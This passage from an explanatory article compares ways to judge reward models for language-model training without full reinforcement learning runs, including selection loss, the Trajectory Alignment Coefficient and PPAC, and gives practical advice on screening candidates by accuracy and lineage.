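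The selection loss should be reported alongside the correlation, because it measures how much worse the policy is when a developer chooses the wrong reward model. Averaging the results of several training runs for each reward model makes the measured loss less noisy. Shang and colleagues used three runs.

Noise makes the selection loss look larger than it is, because part of the top candidate's measured lead is luck. Suppose five reward models are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five will be about 2.3 points above the average, so a random choice will seem to lose 2.3 points when it loses nothing. To avoid this, a researcher can identify the best candidate on half of the prompts and measure the loss on the other half.

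### Tests that avoid training

Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning, such as robotics and games, also want to judge a reward without training a policy on it. One of their measures is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A trajectory is a record of what an agent did, such as one drive by an autonomous car. A person and the reward function each rank the same trajectories or groups of trajectories, and the coefficient is Kendall's τ-b between the two rankings.

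For a language model, each response would be a trajectory. On labelled pairs without ties, the coefficient then equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it has the same weaknesses as accuracy.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how well the coefficient predicts results in a racing game. The researchers calculated it on random subsets of 400 preferences from a vision-language model, then checked whether it predicted which trained agents the same model would prefer. Its predictions were comfortably better than guessing only when the subset had about 100 preferences or more, and the researchers doubt that the coefficient contributed much to their own results.

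*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient anyway, because training any policy in its environments would be too expensive. The researchers also like that it covers all the trajectories, not only the highest-ranked ones. That coverage is reasonable for describing what people want, but it is less helpful for predicting the result of training, which depends heavily on the responses that the reward ranks highest.

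Wang, Ou and colleagues propose a more elaborate measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It tests whether a reward model can rank whole policies whose order is already known. The data are pairs of trajectories that start from the same situation, with one preferred and one rejected. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is if an expert takes over afterwards. This value is $Q^E(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$.
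2. Train a first policy, $\pi_1$, to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve it repeatedly by making the more valuable actions more likely, which gives a series of policies from worst to best.
4. Run each policy, let the candidate reward model score the trajectories, and compare its ranking of the policies with the known order.

The improvement in the third step is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^E(s,a) - \bar Q_k(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

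where $\bar Q_k(s)$ is the average value of the actions that the current policy would take, and α controls the size of the change. Wang, Ou and colleagues prove that each exact update gives a better policy under the unknown true reward. In practice, they approximate the update by training a network.

PPAC is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the starting situations. Suppose there are four policies, ordered from worst to best, and the candidate reward model gives them average rewards of 2.0, 2.6, 2.4 and 3.1. The middle two are swapped in its ranking, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15), or 0.8. The same policies can be used to test every candidate, so no candidate needs its own reinforcement learning run.

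PPAC was a better measure of reward models than earlier ones in experiments, but these covered only gridworlds (simple navigation puzzles) and continuous control tasks. It may not work as well for language models. PPAC assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert, while the preferred response in a chat dataset is often only the better of two mediocre ones. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change PPAC, so it can't detect a reward model whose scores are too close together for fast training. PPAC also uses a series of policies that get closer to the expert, whereas training moves a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

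In LMArena's 2024 results, how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots hardly predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. This adds to the doubt, because the last step of PPAC is a similar test.

### When a trial costs too much

If a developer has dozens of candidates, a policy too large to train repeatedly, or no budget beyond the final run, accuracy is still the best inexpensive way to screen reward models, provided that the test matches the intended use. The prompts should resemble those the policy will receive, the responses should resemble the policy's own, and the labels should follow the same criteria as the final evaluation. The case for using accuracy is strongest with best-of-n sampling, where RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of 113 reward models well.

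Before running PPO, the developer should first choose a reward model from the same lineage as the policy. Choosing the model with the highest RewardBench 2 score loses 6.2 points under PPO when all 17 of Malik and colleagues' reward models are candidates, but only 0.9 when the choice is limited to the 14 from the Tulu lineage. A random choice among the 14 loses 3.2 points, but only 1.1 if the three trained on reversed preferences are left out. Most of the benefit of choosing by accuracy therefore comes from avoiding those three. Choosing by the best-of-16 result loses just 0.3 points, so a best-of-n trial may be worth the modest compute it takes once the lineages match.

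Malik and colleagues advise developers not to download the top reward model on a benchmark but to train their own with the same data and settings, starting from a model of the policy's own lineage. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes 64 GPU-hours per epoch, about a twelfth of the compute for one of their PPO runs.

Preference tests can also underrate a reward model. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that its preference tests and reinforcement learning results disagreed, and attributes this to test sets that don't cover everything a reward model can distinguish. A developer who can run only one or two trials should therefore be cautious about rejecting a candidate that is a few points less accurate than the leader, especially if it was trained differently.
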